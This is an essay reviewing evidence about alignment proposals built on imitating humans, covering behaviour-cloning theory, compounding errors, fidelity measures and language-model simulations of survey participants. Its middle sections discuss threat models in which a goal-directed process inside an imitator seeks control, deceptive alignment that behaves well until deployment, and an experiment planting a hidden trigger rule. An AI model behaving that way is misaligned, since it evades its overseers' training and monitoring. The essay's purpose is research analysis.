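# What evidence would undermine alignment proposals that rely on imitating humans

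## What these proposals assume about imitation, and what counts as evidence against them

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what people want, and keep doing it once they are more capable than the people supervising them. Some proposed solutions rely on imitation. Nobody knows how to write down human values in a form a machine could follow, but there are huge records of human behaviour, and a machine that did what a decent person would do in its place might not need those values written down. The *demonstrator* is the person or people whose behaviour the machine copies, and the *imitator* is the model that copies them.

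Several of the proposals start from a language model and the written record of human work, one from years of recordings of a single person, and another from a physical scan of a brain. All of them need the copy to stay faithful in situations where nobody has checked it, because a copy that could only repeat what was recorded would be of little use. Most of the evidence for and against them is therefore about how imitators behave in unfamiliar situations.

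### Training by imitation and training by reward

The simplest way to make an imitator is behaviour cloning. Developers record a demonstrator's actions and the situations in which they were taken, then train a model to predict the action from the situation, regardless of whether the action was good. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analyse the commonly used version, which minimises the *logarithmic loss*. The loss at each recorded step is log(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave to the action the demonstrator took. This is 0.69 when p is one half and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred, so confident mistakes dominate the training.

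The first stage in training a language model is the same procedure. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the demonstrator is whoever wrote the text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning, so much of the theory below applies both to self-driving cars that drift off the road and to chatbots that lose track of the conversation. One difference is that a language model's demonstrator is a huge number of people, and what the model predicts next depends on which of them seems to be writing.

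In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries different actions, a person or program assigns a reward to the results, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely, whether or not any person would have taken them. RL can therefore produce methods that are better than those its designers had, as well as methods they would have forbidden.

Today's leading models get both kinds of training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in 2026, credits work on both pre-training and reinforcement learning (RL). Anthropic (2026) reports in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that the models were trained on public internet text, other datasets and synthetic data from other models, then given "substantial post-training". Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe all the leading language models of the time as RL agents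 kept close to a purely predictive base model. A penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, keeps them close.

When a commercial model deceives a user or cheats on a task, the cause may be the human text it was trained on, text written by another model, or the reward used in reinforcement learning. The incident counts against imitation only if the same behaviour appears before reinforcement learning, or if it gets worse as the model gets better at predicting people. Good behaviour is not clear evidence for imitation either, because developers may have trained it in afterwards. The most useful evidence compares a base model with the same model after reinforcement learning on one task, but such comparisons are much rarer than anecdotes about finished products.

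### Fidelity and the noise ceiling

Fidelity is how closely the imitator's behaviour matches the demonstrator's in specified situations. The word covers at least three things that people often confuse.

Population fidelity is how closely the distribution of a model's answers matches the distribution of a group's answers. If 60 per cent of the group answer yes to a question, and the model answers yes 60 per cent of the time when asked repeatedly, the match is perfect. This is the measure that matters when researchers use language models in place of survey respondents.

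Individual fidelity is agreement with one particular person. The model just described agrees with a randomly chosen member of the group 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of the time, barely more often than a coin flip would. A model that always answered yes would agree with individuals 60 per cent of the time but would badly misrepresent the group's mix of answers, so individual fidelity and group fidelity can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

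Fidelity of internal workings is a stricter requirement than fidelity of behaviour. Two systems can give identical answers in every situation anyone has tried and still compute them differently, and the difference may only appear when conditions change. To show that the internal workings match, an experimenter has to alter or remove part of the copy and find the same effect that this change has in the original. Whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the causal workings of a particular brain, requires this fidelity by definition. A proposal that copies only outward behaviour does not, but its developers can't fully explain why the copy behaves as it does.

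People are too inconsistent for anyone to imitate them with 100 per cent accuracy. If someone answers the same yes-or-no questions twice, two weeks apart, some of the answers will change. Suppose 80 per cent stay the same. An imitator that reproduced the person perfectly, including this inconsistency, would also agree with either set of answers only 80 per cent of the time. This figure is called the *noise ceiling*. A raw agreement of 68 per cent is therefore better than it looks, because it is 85 per cent of the ceiling.

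The ceiling depends on how the imitator answers, though. If each answer is an independent draw with the same odds, a person who repeats 80 per cent of their answers must give the favoured answer to each question about 89 per cent of the time. A model that always gives the favoured answer will therefore agree with the person 89 per cent of the time, exceeding the supposed 80 per cent ceiling because it is more consistent than the person. A score close to the ceiling means little unless we know whether the model was sampling answers or choosing the likeliest one. The score is also almost unaffected by rare behaviour, since a copy that did something appalling once in ten thousand decisions would lose only a hundredth of a percentage point.

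### Kinds of distribution shift

An imitator learns from one set of situations and then acts in another. Researchers call this difference *distribution shift*. The term covers quite different kinds of shift, and good results on one kind are weak evidence about the others.

Some of the shift comes from the imitator's own errors. If a driving model trained on recordings of a human drifts half a metre towards the verge, it gets a view of the road that is missing from the recordings, because the human never drifted. Shift also arises when the model is given a new task. The training data might show people proving theorems and writing grant applications, but nobody running the laboratory in question. A third source is running the model for longer than the training examples cover. A model can do every hour-long piece of a job well and still fail over a month, as its notes fill up with its own output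 or its priorities change slightly each week, and complete recordings of one person's work over a month are scarce.

An attacker will search for the inputs on which the imitator and the demonstrator differ most. An average fidelity of 99.99 per cent does not protect against an attacker who can pick the remaining case every time. The attacker could also be an RL system, which will search for the same gaps if it earns reward by getting past an imitated human.

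Further training changes the imitator as well as its surroundings. People learn on the job, so a copy must keep updating its weights (the numbers that training sets) to match its original over a long project. Those updates need a target. If the target is success at the task, the copy gradually becomes a reinforcement learner, and its early fidelity is not evidence of how it will behave later.

The last cases are situations that no person has been in, such as thinking at a thousand times normal speed, consulting ten thousand copies of oneself, or holding total power over humanity. No recordings of these situations exist to train on, and no person can supply the right answer for comparison, so experimenters can only test situations that are progressively more similar and argue about how much the remaining differences matter.

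### How small errors compound

The shift that an imitator brings on itself has the best-developed mathematics. Take a task of T steps, and an imitator that departs from its demonstrator at a rate of e per step, measured in the situations that the demonstrator gets into. Until the first mistake the two are on the same path, so the chance that the first mistake falls on any given step is at most e. Now assume the worst about what follows: one mistake lands the imitator somewhere unfamiliar, and every later step is wrong as well. A first mistake at step 1 then costs T mistakes in all, at step 2 it costs T − 1, and so on down to 1. The expected number of mistakes is at most

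e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = e × T(T + 1)/2,

which grows as e × T². Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound in its round form, e × T², and point to problems in which the growth really is quadratic.

With e = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, the rounded bound is 100 mistakes. The sum above comes to about 50, and an exact calculation for this worst case gives about 48. These mistakes are concentrated in a few runs. About 90 runs in 100 contain no mistakes, and each of the others goes wrong for about half the task on average. A tester who watched twenty runs would have roughly a one in seven chance of seeing no mistakes.

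Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Developers first clone the demonstrator. They then let the clone act, collect the situations it gets into, and have the demonstrator label each one with the right action. They add the labelled situations to the data, train again on everything, and repeat. The clone therefore trains on the kinds of situations its own mistakes lead to. The bound falls to u × e × T plus a constant, where u is the most mistakes that a single wrong action can add if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. With u = 1 and the same figures as before, the part that grows with the task is 0.1 mistakes, compared with 100 for cloning alone.

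That improvement depends on two conditions. First, a demonstrator must be available who knows the right action in the situations that the clones themselves produce, because e in the DAgger bound is the error rate in those situations. Second, mistakes must be recoverable, because u is small only when they are. If one wrong action ruins the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. In driving, most steering errors are recoverable, but going over a cliff is not. The failures that alignment researchers worry about are mostly unrecoverable. DAgger has still lasted well as a practical tool. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the problem and the solution in much the same terms, and uses a variant of DAgger.

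For years the quadratic bound was the standard theoretical objection to plain cloning. Foster and colleagues showed that it is less general than it looked by deriving a bound that does not include T, the number of steps in a run. They assume that developers train with the logarithmic loss, that one of the candidate models matches the demonstrator exactly, that the same parameters serve at every step (as they do in a language model), and that the total reward in a run is at most a fixed R. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the imitator's reward then falls short of the demonstrator's by at most 8R × log(2M/δ)/n, where n is the number of recorded runs, M the number of candidate models and δ the chance that the guarantee fails.

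The proof relies on the fact that training with the logarithmic loss directly controls the chance that a run contains any mistake. The classical argument instead takes the per-step error rate e as given and multiplies it by T to get that chance. Training controls the chance of a mistake on the imitator's path as well as the demonstrator's, because the two paths coincide until the first disagreement. If every step carries its own reward, R grows with T and the penalty is linear. DAgger also achieves a linear penalty, but with much more effort. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, clones did as well on long runs as on short ones, or slightly better. Small experiments on generating text gave broadly similar results, with more complications.

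This matters for safety because the reward can be any score between 0 and 1. Rohatgi and colleagues note that, for any such score on whole runs, the imitator's and demonstrator's average scores differ by no more than the Hellinger distance between their distributions over runs (another measure of how far apart two distributions are). If a run without a catastrophe scores 1 and any other run scores 0, the inequality guarantees that the imitator's chance of causing a catastrophe exceeds the demonstrator's by at most that distance, however long the run. This result is very favorable to imitation, but it holds only for starting situations like those in the recordings.

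Human demonstrators also fit these assumptions poorly, because people do not always act the same way in the same situation. For a variable demonstrator, the shortfall shrinks only with the square root of the number of recorded runs, so halving it takes four times as many. When each step carries its own reward, the number of runs needed can again grow as T².

The requirement that some candidate model match the demonstrator exactly looks even harder to meet, since a person acts on memories and private knowledge that no transcript contains. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that without an exact match, the error again depends on sequence length. If the best model in the family has a squared Hellinger distance of 0.0001 from the source, next-token prediction over 1,000 steps can produce a model whose squared distance is on the order of 0.1. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive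 Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy case in which this happens even with unlimited data. A single parameter controls predictions in both a common context and a very rare one. In the rare context, every token pushes the parameter in the same direction, and over a long sequence these pushes add up, so the model fits the rare context at the expense of the common one. For a simple class of models, Jiang and colleagues found a fast algorithm that reduces the amplification over T steps from a factor of order T to one of order √T (about 32 for 1,000 steps). They also proved, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no fast algorithm returning a model of the same class can do better in general. These are worst-case results, and experiments are needed to determine how close large language models come to them.

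Imitation errors can be much worse when actions are continuous quantities, such as the torque on a joint. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed seemingly easy control problems in which the demonstrator is smooth and predictable and the effect of any disturbance dies away quickly. Yet any method that learns only from recordings and returns a similarly smooth, simple controller must, on some of these problems, have an error at least proportional to 1.05 to the power T, up to a cap, where T is the number of steps. That factor is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200.

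The construction uses two possible worlds, each with a demonstrator whose habits keep that world stable and would destabilise the other. The learner cannot tell from the recordings which world it is in, so copying the demonstrator closely risks copying the wrong corrections. This problem does not arise with discrete tokens, because an imitator can reproduce a token exactly. It can only approximate a torque, and in this construction the small errors compound. Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to avoid this compounding, including committing to several actions at a time, using more elaborate random controllers, and recording demonstrations that cover a wide range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops two of these. But when disturbances grow on their own, as in balancing a pole, no method that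 learns from recordings alone avoids exponential growth in error in the worst case.

Language models show a version of compounding error. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful test of it. The researchers gave models a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers, then named one word per turn and had the model keep a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but by the fifteenth, fewer than half of the runs by the best model, Qwen3-32B, were still free of errors. The researchers then rewrote the conversation history to contain a set share of wrong answers. The more errors a history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Larger models handled long tasks better but were just as susceptible to this effect, which the researchers call self-conditioning.

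A good text predictor probably should make more errors when the transcript already contains errors, since a transcript full of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another wrong sum. Sinha and colleagues point out that people usually get better at a task as they repeat it, so the model's behavior fits the transcript but not the person it is supposed to resemble. Qwen3 models trained with RL to think step by step did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting the earlier turns from an ordinary model's context also reduced it.

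### Three claims, and the findings that refute each

A proposal that relies on imitation may claim that its copy of a person will not cause a catastrophe, that it keeps the person's values, or that it is capable enough to matter. Many arguments about imitation go wrong because one side attacks one of these claims while the other side defends a different one.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend only the claim about catastrophe. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they had. A system that took control and let everyone die would be "an extremely poor imitation of any human", and easy to tell from one. The claim would be refuted by an imitator that had good measured fidelity but took drastic actions its demonstrators would not take, for example because a process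 inside it pursued its own end and behaved well until it had a chance to act. Evidence of bias, clumsiness or bad arithmetic would not refute it. The argument is weaker on what a person would do with total control, because the evidence there is necessarily an extrapolation. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) prove a related formal result in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their main theorem shows that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, its probability stays bounded when an imitator acts and can query the demonstrator, with the queries becoming rarer over time.

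A copy can be harmless and still care about the wrong things. The claim that a copy shares the original person's values fails if the copy's priorities shift consistently in one direction over a period in which the person's would have stayed the same or changed differently. Because people's priorities do change, the copy has to be compared with an actual person over the same period, and a single survey at the start proves very little. The claim still holds if the copy wants what the person wants but is worse at getting it.

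The third assumption is that a system built by imitating humans could do the jobs for which people want advanced AI. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls this *performance competitiveness*. He treats it as a condition of success because doing nothing is also quite safe but helps nobody. Evidence could refute this assumption without implying that the imitation is any more dangerous. It could show, for example, that no arrangement of imitated people can do some class of necessary tasks, or that the useful abilities of current models come from reward training and vanish without it.

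A single result can support one claim and undermine another. If a pure imitator began to outperform every person in its training data, that would be encouraging evidence about capability. But the imitator would also be doing things no demonstrator had done, which would weaken the argument that it won't do something because no human ever has.

A finding *refutes* a proposal when it shows that a claim the proposal depends on is false under the conditions the proposal needs, and the proposal can't be repaired without becoming a different one. A finding *weakens* a proposal when it shows that the proposal takes more resources, is safe in a narrower range of uses, or is less likely to work. The self-conditioning result weakens plans for long-running imitators but doesn't refute them, because any of them could trim the history. RL is a better repair, but a plan whose whole safety case is the absence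 of RL can't use it. The theorem on continuous actions refutes the narrow plan of cloning a smooth controller from a narrow set of recordings and trusting it in any stable system. It does not refute plans that use the listed ways out.

### What makes a test informative

People can explain away almost any result with an imitator. Proponents can blame a failure on too little data, and critics can say a success came from too easy a test. Researchers can guard against this by writing down beforehand which result would count against the proposal, on which measure and at what threshold, and preferably getting a proponent to agree. For example, a drop in fidelity from 85 to 70 per cent of the noise ceiling after a month could be disappointing, very good or a refutation, depending on what fidelity people had said they needed.

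The test also has to include a shift that was absent from the model's training data. This is hard to arrange for models trained on much of the public internet, because the questions, the human answers and long discussions of both may be in that data. Using material written after training helps. It also helps to vary one kind of shift at a time, as Sinha and colleagues did when they held the length of the history fixed and changed only the share of mistakes in it.

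A test of imitation needs a human baseline, meaning people in the same situations with the same information and time, because a faithful imitator should fail where people fail. If people get 10 per cent of the items wrong, a faithful imitator will get those same items wrong too. An imitator that makes no errors, or makes them on different items, is unfaithful.

Research on long tasks shows that data can easily look decisive when it isn't. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) starts with the textbook case in which each step independently has a 99 per cent chance of success, so the chance of a flawless run falls below one half at 69 steps. It then cites an analysis of 2,518 agent runs, in which the first mistake often caused the run to fail and the agents seldom noticed their errors. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) suggested that agents fail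 at a constant rate per minute of human working time, but he withdrew this after better fits showed that the rate falls as a task goes on. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), those fits gave a shape parameter of about 0.37 for people and 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models, where 1 means a constant failure rate and lower values mean a falling rate.

People's reliability seems to improve more during a task than models' does, but this difference may not be good evidence about imitation. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* explains that if tasks differ in difficulty, the hard ones produce failures early and the remaining tasks are mostly easy, so the overall failure rate falls even when no agent's reliability changes during any task. Distinguishing this effect from a real change in reliability requires more information than a single success rate for each task length. The agents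 were also trained with RL, not only imitation.

Sample size is another obstacle. To be 95 per cent confident that an error rate is below 0.0001, testers need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. Running that many trials is feasible for short questions but not for month-long projects, and the requirement is meaningless for events that happen once or never. Claims about catastrophe will therefore rest partly on theory and on inspection of the model's workings, and evidence against them may also come from these sources.

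### The fidelity each proposal needs

The seven proposals ask for very different degrees of likeness, and in different places.

| Proposal | Fidelity it needs | Where the fidelity must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Training an AI to act as people act | Population: almost no drastic acts that people would not commit | New tasks, hostile inputs, powers no person has had |
| Learned copy of one person that works for years | Individual, above all in values and judgement | Long running times, further training |
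| Imitative amplification (a model trained to imitate a person who consults the model) | Individual or small group, when answering with the model's help | The model's own errors, passed on from round to round; questions beyond any one person |
| Human imitator as a limit on a reinforcement learner | Population, as accurate probabilities, especially for rare actions | Whatever situations the reinforcement learner seeks out |
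| Predictor that supplies research people would have written | Population: competent and honest researchers | Research that nobody has yet done |
| Models that imitate human overseers | Individual or panel, in judgements more than in actions | Hostile inputs from the system under supervision |
| Whole brain emulation before advanced AI | Internal workings of a particular brain | Long running times, higher speed, an artificial body or none |

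## Training an AI to act as people act

The simplest of the seven proposals is to train a model only to imitate people, then run many copies of it at high speed instead of building superhuman agents. The copies would write software, run experiments and check one another's work, much as the people in the recordings did. Ten thousand copies of a competent engineer, each working at fifty times human speed, would do 500,000 years of engineering work in a year, so the system could be very useful even if no copy were smarter than the engineer it imitates. Because training would not use reinforcement learning, it would never reward a method just because it worked.

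A workforce of imitated engineers would not stop another company from building a superhuman agent, so Cohen and Hutter also want governments to restrict agents that plan over the long term. They worry that including heavy rules for imitation learners in the same effort would only stall it.

### Why an imitator should not take over

The case for safety is that no person has ever taken control of humanity and very few would let everyone die, so an imitator that did both would clearly have failed at its only task. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who expects this outcome should explain carefully how training would go so badly wrong.

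The historical part of the argument is weaker than it sounds. People may have failed to take over the world because they lacked the means, and ten thousand fast copies that cooperate closely would have means that no person has had. The claim about extinction is stronger, since it is about what people want. But a model that accurately copies a whole population also copies its worst members. If one person in a million would gladly end humanity, a developer who runs a million randomly drawn copies should expect about one of them to want this too. Developers can lower that number by choosing whom to imitate.

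Training is also poor at detecting rare behaviour. Suppose that at some step the imitator gives a probability of 0.0001 to a drastic act that the demonstrator would never commit. This adds about 0.0001 to the logarithmic loss, while ordinary uncertainty about the next word adds thousands of times as much. If the recordings never include an opportunity for the act, the tendency adds nothing to the loss. Safety therefore depends on how the model generalises to situations in which it could do great harm. Here Cohen and Hutter appeal to simplicity, arguing that a model that imitates people everywhere is simpler than one that imitates them except under special conditions, and that learning algorithms favour simple explanations of their data.

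They answer six counterarguments. Most describe a process inside the imitator that has its own goals and takes over the imitator's behaviour to pursue them, and several lead to testable predictions.

### Predicting a person may take more than being one

A model predicting what a person will write has to work out who is writing, what she knows and what she tends to get wrong, all without access to her memories. The writer doesn't have to do any of this. Text also records facts that come from outside the writer's mind. A nurse can read a temperature off a thermometer and type it into the notes, but a model predicting those notes has to estimate the temperature from the symptoms. To do this very well, it would need to know more about fevers than the nurse does.

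Faithful imitation is demanding. Training scores a human imitator on all of people's quirks and lapses, so it has to learn them whether or not they matter to the job. A reinforcement learner that designs chips need not model people at all, and one that bargains with them may need only a rough model. Dangerous agents could therefore arrive before imitators that are faithful enough to trust. Supporters can reply that any agent capable of outwitting humanity must also model people's strategic thinking and spend time planning. But developers of the leading models have so far added reinforcement learning to imitation rather than relying on imitation alone.

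Some evidence also suggests that predictors have abilities they don't show. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that language models struggle to "unknow" facts that the simulated person would not know. The models reproduce many typical human mistakes, but usually less often than people make them. If predicting a person well takes abilities beyond that person's own, it matters what else a model might do with those abilities.

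### Goals inside the predictor

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, raised an early version of this worry in 2008. In Cohen and Hutter's restatement, accurate prediction sometimes requires deciding what to pay attention to and think about, and those decisions serve the goal of accuracy. Control of the world's resources makes most goals easier to reach, so the part of the model that makes the decisions will seek control. Yudkowsky's shorter version from 2023 is that a model able to simulate a person's means-end reasoning must itself be capable of such reasoning. Cohen and Hutter add the alarming step that this reasoning would then reveal how useful control over people is.

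Their reply is that such a subroutine would have no reason to learn that its actions can affect Earth. Its actions have only ever changed the calculation it belongs to, and it finishes when the prediction comes out. The hypothesis that its choices affect only that calculation explains everything it has observed. Supposing that they also affect events on Earth requires extra assumptions to connect them to a particular computer, and no observation supports that connection. The subroutine may represent Earth in detail, as the source of the text it predicts, without treating it as something it can change. Means-end reasoning can also produce a plan without carrying it out. A model can calculate how an imitated manager would get computers built and still output only the manager's next email.

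The reply is most convincing for a model trained once on a fixed archive. If developers keep retraining the model on its own conversations, the archive will include examples of the model's outputs changing what people write next. Those examples will provide the missing evidence for the larger picture of the world.

An experiment could help decide between Yudkowsky's argument and Cohen and Hutter's. A predictor trained only on fixed records would write one side of a conversation and predict the other. It could write what the imitated person would have written, or it could steer the conversation towards small talk to make the replies easier to predict. If predictors sacrificed accurate imitation to steer, and did so more as they became more capable, Yudkowsky's argument would gain a lot of support. If they never steered, even when it was easy, Cohen and Hutter's argument would. Language models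 often fall into repetition for other reasons, so the experimenters would have to check that the steering stops when it no longer makes prediction easier.

### Planning like a person, or better than one

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), David Krueger argues that because human decisions come from a planning process, a flexible model biased toward simple explanations should learn something close to that process, but probably not an exact copy. Even a small error in a planner can matter a great deal. For example, a person may plan a limited distance ahead and want a limited amount of something, while the model infers a planner without either limit. Krueger was far from certain about this, noting that the errors might be harmless and that developers could deliberately choose models that cannot represent planning.

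Cohen and Hutter answer the objection that a model might learn to "accomplish X optimally" because that idea is simpler than "accomplish X as a person would". They argue that the training data rule this out, because even the most thorough people do not take over the world to make sure they finish a task, and a model capable of doing so should be able to learn the difference. A model that planned like a person in most contexts and optimally in a few would be needlessly complicated. Developers also could not easily collect a dataset of purely optimal actions by accident, because people cannot recognise which actions are optimal.

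This argument assumes that the learner compares complete explanations against all of the data. But neural networks learn in stages, and one might learn to plan in general before it learns the human limits on planning. For part of its training, it would then be a more ruthless planner than anyone it was copying. Testing for this means examining copies saved throughout training as well as the finished model.

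A suitable test would be to train a model only on the decisions of people who look about three moves ahead in some game, then give it positions where looking six moves ahead leads to a different move. If Cohen and Hutter are right, the model will miss the deeper move about as often as the players do, whereas Krueger's view implies that it will find the move more often than they do, at least at some stage. The direction of the error matters more than its size, because playing worse than the players isn't evidence of planning further ahead than they do. Studies of economic choices, discussed below, already provide some evidence about the direction.

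### Behaving well until training ends

Hubinger and colleagues introduced *deceptive alignment* in 2019. Their examples involve reinforcement learning, so Cohen and Hutter first adapt the argument to imitation and then answer it. In the adapted version, one part of the network has its own goal and understands that the network is in training and that training alters networks that predict people badly. That part therefore lets the network imitate people well, which keeps its goal intact, and acts on the goal after developers deploy the network. This network scores as well on the recordings as an ordinary imitator, so developers cannot use the scores to tell the two apart.

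Cohen and Hutter doubt that such a part would form. It would have to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth and that it persists from one training update to the next. But training selects only for good predictions, and neither belief improves any prediction.

Cohen and Hutter also doubt that the schemer would survive training. Its only useful job throughout is to approve the output of the part that imitates people, and they write that "A rock could do that." Every update pushes the parameters towards better prediction, so training should gradually repurpose the schemer's idle parameters. Cohen and Hutter admit that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. Parameters that serve both the schemer and the imitator complicate it, though they expect the scheming to decay there too. The argument also assumes that training has some use for the idle parameters.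 If those parameters neither help nor hurt prediction, the pressure to change them could be slight.

Researchers could measure that pressure by giving a predictive model a hidden rule. The model would behave as people do until it saw a particular sign that training was over, then do something that no demonstrator did. They would then continue ordinary imitation training on data that never contain the sign, and see how long the rule lasts. Quick decay would support Cohen and Hutter. If the rule survived as much training as the model had originally received, that would be strong evidence against their claim about survival.

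Planting a rule in a predictor can't show that such rules arise by themselves. To show that, researchers would need to find a predictor that nobody had tampered with and whose behaviour changed, in a way that people's does not, when its input suggested that training was over.

### How well language models match groups of people

These tests concern rare or hidden behaviour. There is far more evidence about ordinary behaviour, because social scientists want to use language models in place of paid participants and have checked how closely the models' answers match people's.

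The broadest comparison is by Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*. They combined 20 datasets of multiple-choice questions that people in more than 130 countries had answered, and had 45 models predict how each group's answers would divide. The score measures how much closer the prediction comes to the real division than an even split does. Suppose 70 per cent of people choose A and 30 per cent choose B. An even split is wrong by 20 points. A model that predicts 60 and 40 is wrong by 10, and so scores about 50 out of 100. (The benchmark divides by the average error of an even split across the whole dataset, which avoids dividing by zero.)

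The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero, which is worse than guessing an even split. The models were best at predicting stated opinions and self-descriptions, and worse at predicting choices, such as gambles and moral dilemmas. They did very badly on questions about manipulativeness, conspiracy theories and which jokes are funny. Scores were about 10 points lower when the models had to predict the answers of people with a particular level of religious practice rather than those of the general population.

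These models are old, and scores rose steadily with model size, so newer models may do considerably better. Extra reasoning time made almost no difference. Across eight models, the scores correlated at 0.94 with a test of broad academic knowledge but only at 0.48 with competition mathematics. Predicting people seems to require knowing a lot about the world, though eight models is a small sample.

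Models do better at predicting what an experiment will show. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 American participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond to each version of the material, then compared the responses across versions to predict the effects. Many of the experiments came out after GPT-4's training data ended, so it could not have memorised those results. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues from the same project, reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, as good as human forecasters or better. However, correlation ignores scale, so a model that predicted every effect to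 be three times its true size would still score a perfect 1.

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, show that a model can reproduce an experiment's statistical result without matching how people behave. They ran 11 models through nine experiments from operations management, the study of how businesses handle stock, queues and suppliers. The best model reproduced seven of the nine results, by a stricter standard than the human replication had used. But the spread of the models' answers often differed greatly from the spread among people, even for the strongest models. The models tended to miss the extremes and the clusters that form when people follow different strategies.

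Every model failed an experiment in which buyers had to decide whether to order a product of unknown quality, knowing how long the wait was and whether some earlier buyers might have inside information. If some buyers are informed, a long queue suggests that the product is good and an empty one suggests that it is bad. DeepSeek made only the first inference, and GPT-4 made only the second. At a three-week wait, DeepSeek's purchase rate rose from 0.7 to 89.1 per cent when informed buyers might be present. A simulation of a crowd needs both inferences, and one simulated buyer's error distorts the information that reaches the next.

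### Too little variety

In the auction study in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025), a seller sets the lowest price they will accept, between 0 and 100, in each of 60 rounds. The researchers gave each of 40 simulated sellers the age, gender, race and field of study of a real participant. They measured the variety of choices in bits of entropy, which is zero when every choice is the same and rises by one each time the number of equally common choices doubles.

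| Sellers | Average price | Standard deviation | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | 23.3 | 5.08 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.4 | 8.4 | 2.92 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2 | 7.6 | 2.96 |
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 11.7 | 1.43 |

Five bits correspond to about 32 equally common prices, and 1.43 bits to fewer than three. Changing the sampling temperature, the usual setting for making a model's output more random, did not help. Showing a model the first 30 rounds of a real seller's prices and telling it to continue in the same way halved the gap between its prices and that seller's later prices, from 0.62 to 0.31 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. The simulated sellers were still less varied than real ones.

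Feng and colleagues describe the models as converging on rational, profit-maximising behaviour, but the models' prices look cautious and uniform rather than optimal. Convergence on the optimum would give Krueger some support, since the imitation would be erring in that direction. By standard auction theory, the most profitable minimum price is about 42 for one of the two bidder populations in the experiment and 63 for the other, however many bidders there are. The models' average prices were further below these optimal prices than people's were. The models earned slightly more than people because they avoided the extreme prices that some people tried.

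Zhang and colleagues' forecasting experiment also had mixed results. It measured how strongly forecasters react to their latest error. The ideal reaction is 0 in a stable market and 0.94 in an unstable one. People averaged 0.59 and 0.89, while GPT-4's figures were 0.16 and 0.33. Like people, GPT-4 reacted too much in the stable market and too little in the unstable one. But it reacted less than people did in both, so it was closer to the ideal in the stable market and much further from it in the unstable one. A planner that had lost its human limits would have been closer to the ideal than people were in both markets.

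Neither study is a clean test of imitation, because all the models were assistants. Zhang and colleagues also told theirs to maximise profit, as the experimental instructions told people to. A model that follows that instruction more strictly than a bored student does is behaving as its developers intended.

### Simulations of particular people

Some applications need a copy of one person. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,052 American adults. Each person spoke with an AI interviewer for about two hours and completed surveys, economic games and experiments. In the latest version of the study, this material goes into the prompt of Claude Opus 5.5, which predicts answers it has not seen. Participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, and their consistency provides a noise ceiling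 for the predictions.

| Method | Agreement with the person's survey answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Giving everyone the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Model also trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

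The best simulation that works from a prompt alone reaches 92 per cent of the ceiling, which is set by each person's own consistency. Giving everyone the most common answer reaches 75 per cent without using any information about the individual. The simulation covers about two thirds of the distance between that guess and the ceiling, which is a fairer summary of its performance. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the widely quoted figure of 85 per cent, from an earlier version of the study, was also a share of the ceiling and not a rate of agreement.

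The interviews did not improve predictions of choices in the economic games, where participants' decisions affected real money. The average error was 0.27 for predictions from demographics alone and 0.29 for predictions from interviews and surveys. When people repeated the games, their choices differed from their original ones by 0.21 on average. The simulated choices were also skewed too far towards earning the most money, and training on other participants' answers did not correct this.

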